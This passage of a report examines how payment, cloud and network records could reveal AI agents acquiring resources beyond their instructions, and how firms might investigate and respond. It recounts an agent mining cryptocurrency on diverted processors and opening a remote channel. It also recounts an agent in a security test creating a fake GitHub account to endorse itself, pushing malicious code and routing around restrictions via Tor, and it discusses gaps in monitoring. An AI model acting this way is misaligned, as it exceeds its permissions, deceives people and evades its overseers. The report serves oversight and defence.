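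The agent mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors it had diverted from training, although no prompt had asked for mining and the tasks didn't require it. In one instance it also opened a remote-access channel to an outside address.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of the training, a phrase that recalls Bostrom's thesis. The paper doesn't give the amount mined, the wallet that received any coins, or the date the mining began, so it is unclear how long the mining went unnoticed or whether the agent had any use for the money. ROME was a fairly modest model. It solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, and today's leading models solve many more.

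The bill would have been a poor way to discover the mining, because the processors were already assigned to the project. If mining takes up a fraction $f$ of the chips' time, the training job lasts

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times as long as it should. At 5%, the job takes about 1.05 times as long, which nobody would question. With the 50% margin from the invoice example, the job would stay within its expected use until mining took up a third of the chips' time. The coins might leave a payment record later, if someone exchanged them for ordinary money. But that record would show income, not the computing power that produced it.

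### Free accounts in a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack computer networks. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that targeted real people and organisations outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among that model's 43, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs.

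In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the test. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the agent opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and then a second account, which it used to pose as another person and endorse the first account's work. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

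One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An agent that takes over an existing account leaves no sign-up record, so a firm that counted only new accounts would miss the takeover, even though the agent now has resources its deployer did not give it.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. However, the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran. In October, AISI (2026) reported that it had since done extensive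 work on monitoring and sandboxing.

A GitHub account is free, so opening one would have left no payment record. GitHub's records were more useful because they show when each account was opened and what it posted. If a second account does little except support the first, that is a reason to suspect that both have the same owner.

AISI set the goal but never told the agent to deceive anyone, nor did it tell the agent to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't succeed within the scope of the task. This only partly explains the behavior, because the agent did the same in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. The extra accounts were therefore excess use in service of that task, like most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

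The agent's reasoning did not establish what it believed about its targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Account records can at least show what the agent obtained, whatever it believed.

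In the same month, OpenAI agents also gained access without paying when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, notes that no human directed the agents.

### Stolen keys and the victim's bill

Payment data revealed a theft from a three-person agency, which AWS charged $14,000 in a day. According to InfoQ, which relies on a LinkedIn post by the AWS consultant Tobias Schmidt, attackers took access keys from a machine the agency rented and used them to run Claude models. That account doesn't suggest that an AI agent decided to steal the keys.

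Because billing lagged behind use, the agency learned of the theft only when its card was charged. The thieves' own payment records would have shown no cloud purchases. If they were using the models to run an agent, that agent's ratio of spending to expected use would have been zero, while the agency's ratio was in the tens of thousands.

A thief can also exploit a stolen model key faster than a stolen cloud login. Mining cryptocurrency with a cloud login takes days, because the thief has to start the machines, avoid notice and turn the computing into coins. InfoQ points out that a thief with a model key can start reselling calls almost immediately and needs no machines.

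Business Standard (2026) reports an extreme example from the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker used a stolen cloud key to send nearly 200,000 requests to a model service in two minutes. At that rate, the invoice agent's 9,000 calls would take about five seconds instead of nine hours. Even an alert based on activity logs would probably have come after the burst ended. A preset quota on calls could have limited the damage.

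An agent might also pay a reseller for stolen computing power. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reported a warning from Google that criminals use stolen access to set up proxy services, which can pass other people's requests through a victim's account. The agent's card statement would show a charge from an unfamiliar seller, perhaps well below the normal price, while the full cost would appear on the victim's bill. A spending ratio would then understate how much computing power the agent had obtained.

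### An agent that looks for exposed models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent built to find AI models that anyone on the internet can reach and use them without paying. Researchers caught it with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The decoy recorded the request but did not carry it out.

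The operators instructed the model to find new targets, steal data and passwords, and install mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Gathering computing power was therefore the assigned task. Unlike ROME's mining, it was not excess use, because the operators wanted as much as the agent could get. A victim would have had trouble distinguishing the two cases, since an unauthorised miner looks much the same on a server whether a person ordered it or an agent chose to run it.

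The cost to the victim depends on what was exposed. If it was a company's gateway to a paid model, every call adds to the company's bill, as it did for the agency. If it was a model running on the victim's own hardware, the intruder uses the victim's electricity and processing time. If the extra work raises a server's power draw by 500 watts for a full day, it adds 12 kilowatt-hours, or about $2 at typical American prices, which few people would notice on an electricity bill. The server's request log could show the intruder's calls immediately, but an owner who left the server open by mistake probably isn't reading the log.

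The operators avoid paying in both situations. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, adds that they gain anonymity and avoid possible account bans by a model provider. They never became customers, so no provider has done a KYC check on them.

Misuse is easier to detect on a decoy than on a real server, because a decoy has no legitimate users, so every request is suspect. The evidence therefore doesn't show how long a real victim would take to notice, or how many victims there were. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most came from people or programs scanning for models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings.

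Other security companies have seen similar activity. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes decoys that caught three operators between March and May 2026, all using exposed models to power their own tools. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly reachable servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models on one's own machines. These companies sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise the danger, but their decoys recorded real attempts.

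### How much a clean payment record proves

In these cases, an agent's card statement could look normal while the agent was taking accounts or computing power elsewhere. A lack of payment alerts is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears.

The absence of a payment alert is weaker evidence that an agent isn't overreaching if some overreaching agents take resources without paying. Suppose one agent in 100 is overreaching, and the alert flags 1% of the agents that aren't. If all overreaching agents pay and the alert flags 90% of them, an agent with no alert has about a 0.1% chance of overreaching. If half of them don't pay, the alert flags only 45% of them, and the chance is about 0.56%. Nobody knows the real share of overreaching agents that don't pay.

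Strict payment limits might increase that share. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took far more shortcuts when researchers blocked the approved route, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules. If a deployer sets a budget below what the task needs, the limit could stop an ordinary purchase and lead the agent to look for computing power elsewhere. The card issuer would have a record of only the refused payment.

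Network monitoring could cover some of this gap. It should also produce fewer of the false alerts that payment data produces, because it doesn't depend on a purchase. However, the deployer may be the only one holding the network records, while outside firms hold payment records whether or not the deployer cooperates. AISI found the problem in its own network data, and a less careful deployer could have ignored the alert or never collected the data. If the agent runs on a cloud provider's machines, the provider can monitor traffic independently of the deployer, as Alibaba's cloud business did for a team in its own group.

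## Investigating an alert and deciding what to do

An alert shows that something unusual happened, but not why. Someone then has to find the cause and choose a response, often within hours, because an agent that is still running may still be spending.

### Four explanations of excess use

Excess use has four main explanations. A software fault can make an agent buy the same thing repeatedly, as apparently happened on DN42. A thief may have stolen the deployer's keys or card details. The deployer may have asked for growth without telling the bank or cloud provider. Or the agent may have acquired resources beyond its instructions, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency without being asked.

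| Question | Who can answer it | What the answer could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Did the deployer want the purchase? | The deployer | If so, requested growth |
| Which login made the request, and from which machine? | The cloud provider or model vendor | An unfamiliar machine points to theft |
| Did the same request repeat, perhaps after an error message? | The cloud provider | Identical repeats point to a fault |
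| What did the extra capacity do? | The cloud provider in outline, the deployer in detail | Work for strangers points to theft |
| Does the person named on a new account know about it? | That person | If not, theft or an agent using a false name |
| What was the agent doing just before the request? | The deployer, or the company that runs the agent | A plan to get more than the task needed points to the agent |

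The quickest check is usually to ask the deployer whether it made the order. The provider should phone a number it had on file before the agent started work, because an agent that manages the deployer's email could answer an emailed question itself. Deployers also have a motive to deny orders they made, since a provider may reduce the bill after a theft or a mistake.

The explanations can overlap. If an agent misreads "1.0 servers" as "10 servers", it has made a mistake and also exceeded its instructions. An investigator can test whether it misread the number by telling it to release the extra nine servers. It should comply if that was the only problem, but a misreading would not explain why it released them and then rented nine more elsewhere. Even an agent that deliberately exceeded its instructions may have done so only to finish its assigned task sooner.

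### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an alert flags the invoice company's cloud spending. Before investigating, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a software fault caused the spending, 25% that someone used stolen credentials, 24% that the growth was requested, and 1% that the agent acquired resources nobody requested. With the cloud provider's help, the analyst finds that the company's card also pays for an account in another person's name. A server on that account is still running three days after the agent finished the invoices.

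The analyst estimates how likely this finding would be under each explanation. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the starting beliefs:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)},$$

where $H_i$ is an explanation and $E$ is the finding. All the numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Starting belief | Likelihood of the finding | Product | Updated belief |
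|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 50% | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 10.6% |
| Stolen credentials | 25% | 0.10 | 0.0250 | 53.2% |
| Requested growth | 24% | 0.05 | 0.0120 | 25.5% |
| Unrequested acquisition | 1% | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 10.6% |

The finding raises the probability of unrequested acquisition from 1% to about 11%, but theft is still the most likely explanation at about 53%. The finding is five times as likely if the agent acted on its own than if a thief was responsible. But theft was 25 times as likely as unrequested acquisition before the finding, so it is still five times as likely after it.

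The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which nobody can yet estimate well. If the analyst had started at 0.1% for unrequested acquisition and scaled the other three probabilities to match, the finding would have raised it to about 1%. If the analyst had started at 5%, the finding would have raised it to 38%.

The analyst can then ask two of the questions in the first table. The provider's log shows that the request came from the agent's own login on its usual server. Suppose the chance of this is 10% if a thief is responsible and 90% otherwise. The deployer denies by phone having asked for any growth. Suppose a deployer who had asked would deny it 10% of the time, and one who hadn't would deny it 95% of the time.

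| Explanation | After the finding | After the login check | After the deployer's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 10.6% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Stolen credentials | 53.2% | 11.2% | 19.8% |
| Requested growth | 25.5% | 48.4% | 9.0% |
| Unrequested acquisition | 10.6% | 20.2% | 35.6% |

Two inexpensive checks have made theft much less likely. Their results fit a fault and unrequested acquisition equally well, so those two explanations remain equally likely, and more results of the same kind would not distinguish them. The agent's own logs might, but only the deployer or the company running the agent is likely to have them.

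### What excess use and modest use prove

Excess resource use is evidence against a bounded goal, because an agent with such a goal should stop acquiring resources once it has finished. Modest use is much weaker evidence for a bounded goal, since an agent that would take fifty servers if it could may rent only one because its card has a $168 limit or because it can't use more yet.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent with a bounded goal shows excess use in 5% of months, mostly because of faults, and an agent with wider aims shows it in 20%. If an observer initially sees a 1% chance that the agent has wider aims, one month of excess use raises that probability to 3.9%, while one month without it lowers the probability only to 0.84%.

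Twelve modest months would lower it to about 0.13% if each month were an independent test, but they usually aren't independent. If a tight spending limit kept the agent from acquiring anything in January and the limit is still there in December, the later months add almost no evidence. An observer who raised the limit because of a clean year would be relying on a period when the agent had little opportunity to misbehave.

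Modest resource use is more informative when the agent could easily have taken more. A deployer could leave $1,000 of unassigned cloud credit within the agent's reach for a month and see whether the agent uses it. This works only if the agent has some use for the credit and doesn't recognise it as a test.

### Choosing a response

The table lists five responses, starting with the one that does least damage if the deployer wanted the purchase.

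| Response | Cost if the alert is wrong | Who may usually take it |
|---|---|---|
| Query: ask the deployer about the purchase | A few minutes | Any firm that has the deployer as a customer |
| Cap: hold spending or capacity at its present level | A slower job | The deployer, or a bank or provider whose contract allows it |
| Pause: stop the agent's payments or machines for some hours | A missed deadline | The same parties |
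| Freeze: block the whole account | Unpaid staff, a website offline | A bank or provider with grounds in its contract or the law, or an authority with a court order |
| Report: give the customer's name and records to an authority | A suspicion that the firm can't easily withdraw | A bank that suspects a crime, or a cloud provider in narrower circumstances |

A deployer can cap or pause its own agent at any time, for example by cancelling its access key. Cloud providers mostly rely on their terms of service. Heim and colleagues note that providers could add rules about AI to these terms and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. They also suggest fines as an alternative to cutting customers off, and want to separate checking for violations from punishing them so that a failed check need not lead to lost access.

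Payment firms have less freedom in some places. Under the European Union's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a contract may allow the card issuer to block a card for security reasons, suspected fraud or unauthorised use, or, on a credit card, because the customer may be unable to pay. A large but authorised order for servers does not clearly fit any of these reasons. Denton's proposed power to cut agents off in high-risk situations would probably need new legislation.

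How certain a firm should be depends on what the response costs. If $p$ is the probability that the response is warranted, $B$ is the benefit when it is and $C$ is the cost when it isn't, the firm should act when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

Suppose a one-day pause would cost the deployer $200 if the alert is false but save $600 if it is real. The firm should then pause the agent if $p$, the probability that the alert is real, is above 25%. If a freeze would cost $5,000 when the alert is false and save $1,000 when it is real, $p$ would need to be at least 83% to justify it.

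Different responses also depend on different probabilities. A pause is warranted whenever the deployer doesn't want the spending, whether the cause is a fault, a thief or the agent. After the analyst's first finding, the probabilities of these causes add up to about 74%, which justifies a pause but not a freeze. A report that an AI agent was acquiring resources on its own initiative would have only an 11% chance of being correct. The firm can therefore stop the spending long before it knows the cause. When it does, it should keep the server's disk and logs, because deleting the server could destroy the only evidence of why the agent rented it.

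### Wrongful account closures in banking

Banks have often closed accounts on weak evidence. Firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25, about ten times the 45,091 of 2016/17, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The trade body UK Finance responded that banks close a small proportion of accounts, and only after extensive review, according to O'Donnell's *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (2026). The FCA's figures don't show how many closures were mistakes.

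Complaints give a partial indication of how often firms wrongly close accounts. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,858 complaints about closed accounts in 2023/24, up from 2,281 three years earlier, according to Parliament's Treasury Committee (2024). The ombudsman ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, compared with 27% or less in each of the previous three years.

*Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco* (Kubiak, 2024) reports that 705 of the complaints involved financial crime concerns or politically exposed persons, such as politicians and their relatives. Firms ended 408,218 relationships for financial crime reasons that year, about 580 for every such complaint. The low complaint rate may mean that most closures were justified, or that customers who never learned the reason didn't know what to challenge.

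Banks can't always give a clear reason for closing an account. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found closures based on "non-specific financial crime concerns", including general unease about certain groups of customers. Several firms had to correct their recorded reasons after checking files by hand, and many had recorded large numbers of cases as "other". The FCA focused on refusals and closures rather than suspensions, partly because a firm can reverse a suspension. But it warned that suspensions can also do significant harm, and said firms should investigate within a reasonable time.

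A case from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman shows how one unusual payment can lead to an account closure. A NatWest customer sent a large sum to a country the bank considered high-risk. The payment triggered a marker on the account, and the bank wrongly concluded that the customer lived in that country. It apologised and suggested that proof of address might keep the account open. After receiving the documents, it said it would close the account anyway unless the customer raised the balance to £250,000. The ombudsman's adjudicator sided with the customer. A cloud provider could make a similar mistake if it treated a burst of server rentals as proof of what kind of customer it had.

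Controls can also be used for purposes other than the one they were built for. In the United States, more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost their accounts over a few months in 2026. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts saw this as a response to the Trump administration's immigration policies. In October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, found that nine of the top American banks had dropped customers over their political or religious views, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*. The FCA found no evidence of account closures for these reasons in Britain, but cautioned that the banks' records were poor.

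The banks may have been following earlier guidance. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes in *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* that many of the closures the OCC criticised in late 2025 appear consistent with the OCC's own former rules on reputational risk. Regulators could likewise later change their minds about a provider that suspended agents under a vague standard of "excess".

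British rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 require a payment firm to give 90 days' notice and specific reasons when it ends an open-ended contract made since that date, according to DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025). Firms previously had to give two months' notice but no reason, and they still don't have to give any minimum notice if they suspect criminal use, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. DLA Piper lists exceptions for money laundering, terrorist funding, immigration and public order, and says corporate customers can agree to opt out of the rules. Excess use by an agent fits none of these exceptions, so a payment firm that wanted to end a small company's contract over it would probably have to wait 90 days, with a cap or a pause as its only quick remedy.

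American banks are allowed to explain why they closed an account, as long as they don't disclose a suspicious activity report. Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that they should have to.

### What privacy law allows firms to share

In the United States, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits federal agencies' access to the bank records of individuals and small partnerships, so it protects a sole trader but not an incorporated business like the invoice company. A bank may tell an agency that it has information about a possible violation of the law, but this exception seldom applies because excess use is not in itself illegal. In September 2025, the OCC reminded banks of the limits on releasing customers' records and of the proper use of suspicious activity reports, according to the law firm Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial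 Findings From Debanking Review*.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that store or transmit customers' data, which generally includes cloud providers. With some exceptions, they may not give the contents of that data to anyone, or give other customer records to the government, without legal process. The exceptions include the customer's consent, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and protection of the provider's own property. Investigators with a subpoena can get the customer's name, session times and means of payment. They usually need a court order for more detailed records and a warrant for the contents. It is less clear whether the Act covers vendors of hosted AI models.

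The Act lets a provider give private parties records other than the contents of communications. An American cloud provider may therefore find it legally easier to tell a card issuer about an agent's extra servers than to tell a regulator, although its own privacy promises may prevent both.

In the European Union, preventing fraud can provide the legal basis that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for sharing personal data, but wanting to know an agent's aims probably isn't enough. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, so a provider that automatically froze a sole trader's account might need a human to review the decision. A separate 2002 directive protects the confidentiality of communications, mainly on telephone and messaging services, and would be relevant if an investigator wanted to read the messages an agent had sent.

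### Who pays when an agent overspends

The deployer will usually have to pay for an agent's excess purchases, because it opened the account and gave the agent the means to pay. Refund rules mostly cover theft and fraud.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, describes a gap in the UK's payment rules. In its hypothetical example, a very small business lets an agent pay invoices under £1,000, and a fraudster sends one with hidden text instructing the agent to use different bank details. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it set up the agent, which would rule out the refund for unauthorised payments. A separate scheme refunds customers whom a fraudster has tricked into paying, but its rules don't make clear whether tricking the customer's software counts.

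If an agent rents fifty real servers from an honest provider, its deployer has an even weaker claim because there is no fraudster. The deployer would have to show that the purchase went beyond what it had consented to. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients, and notes that the rules don't establish which one a customer grants by setting up an agent. A signed mandate with a $168 budget would be useful evidence of what the deployer consented to, as well as in a search for excess use.

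American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. The cap doesn't apply if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a deployer who gives an agent a card number has probably given it at least one of these kinds of authority. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data rather than an unexpected bill. If a fault in the agent caused overspending, the deployer may have a claim against the developer under their contract.

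Responsibility for harm to third parties is harder to assign. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Before a court can hold anybody responsible, someone has to connect the action to a person. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of "thin" identity. Payment and cloud records could help, because they show whose account paid for the agent.

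### Vendors that earn money from excess use

Because cloud providers and model vendors earn money from excess use, they may be tempted not to mention it, probably most of all when the amounts are small. Suppose a server that nobody needs brings in $40 and costs the provider $24 to run. If the provider warns the customer, the customer cancels and the provider earns nothing. If it stays silent, and one customer in ten notices and gets a full refund, the provider makes an average of

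$$0.9 \times \$40 - \$24 = \$12.$$

Now suppose the excess usage is billed at $1,000, costs the provider $600, and is noticeable enough that 60% of customers complain and get a refund. A provider that stays silent then loses $200 on average. These figures are invented, but they suggest that providers have a financial reason to catch dramatic overspending like that on DN42 and much less reason to catch a forgotten server. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, running them costs almost nothing, and the provider makes money by staying silent in both cases.

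Card issuers also earn fees on purchases, but they lose money if the deployer can't pay, so they have more reason to act on a large bill. A model vendor that also runs the agent has a different conflict of interest. It holds the logs that could distinguish a fault from unrequested acquisition, and either finding might embarrass it or expose it to a claim. Sending every provisioning event to the deployer automatically would help, because the vendor would no longer decide which purchases to warn about.

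### Whether the law should require reports

One argument for a legal duty to report excess use is that providers who report customers voluntarily may lose them to providers who don't, whereas a duty would bind both. In the United States, a duty could also give cloud providers a lawful way to send records to the government, which the Stored Communications Act now largely prevents. Precedents besides banking include laws, mentioned by Heim and colleagues, that require compute providers to report child sexual abuse material. Egan and Heim, who want mandatory reports on certain very large customers, argue that these reports would also help the government build its own expertise in AI. They also recommend official guidance on what providers may tell one another without breaking competition law.

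The case against mandatory reporting is stronger for small agents than for large training runs. Unlike abuse material, which is illegal and which a provider can recognise, excess use is legal and has to be estimated. If the law punished missed reports, as it does in banking, providers would probably report almost every alert. If overreaching agents are as rare as in the earlier example of a million accounts, about 99% of those reports would be wrong. Providers might also close the accounts of customers they had reported, to be safe. If the law also made reports secret, as it does for banks, a provider might hesitate to ask the deployer about a purchase.

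Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of government overreach. In many cases, they would have providers keep records and hand them over only when an existing law or a warrant requires it, and they would limit routine reports to cases such as large training runs. For ordinary agents, requiring providers to keep provisioning records and notify the deployer promptly would probably achieve more than requiring them to notify the state, since the deployer can usually stop the agent within minutes. Reporting to an authority helps most when no deployer is available to stop the agent, for example when an account is in a false name, nobody answers the provider's questions and the agent is still renting machines.
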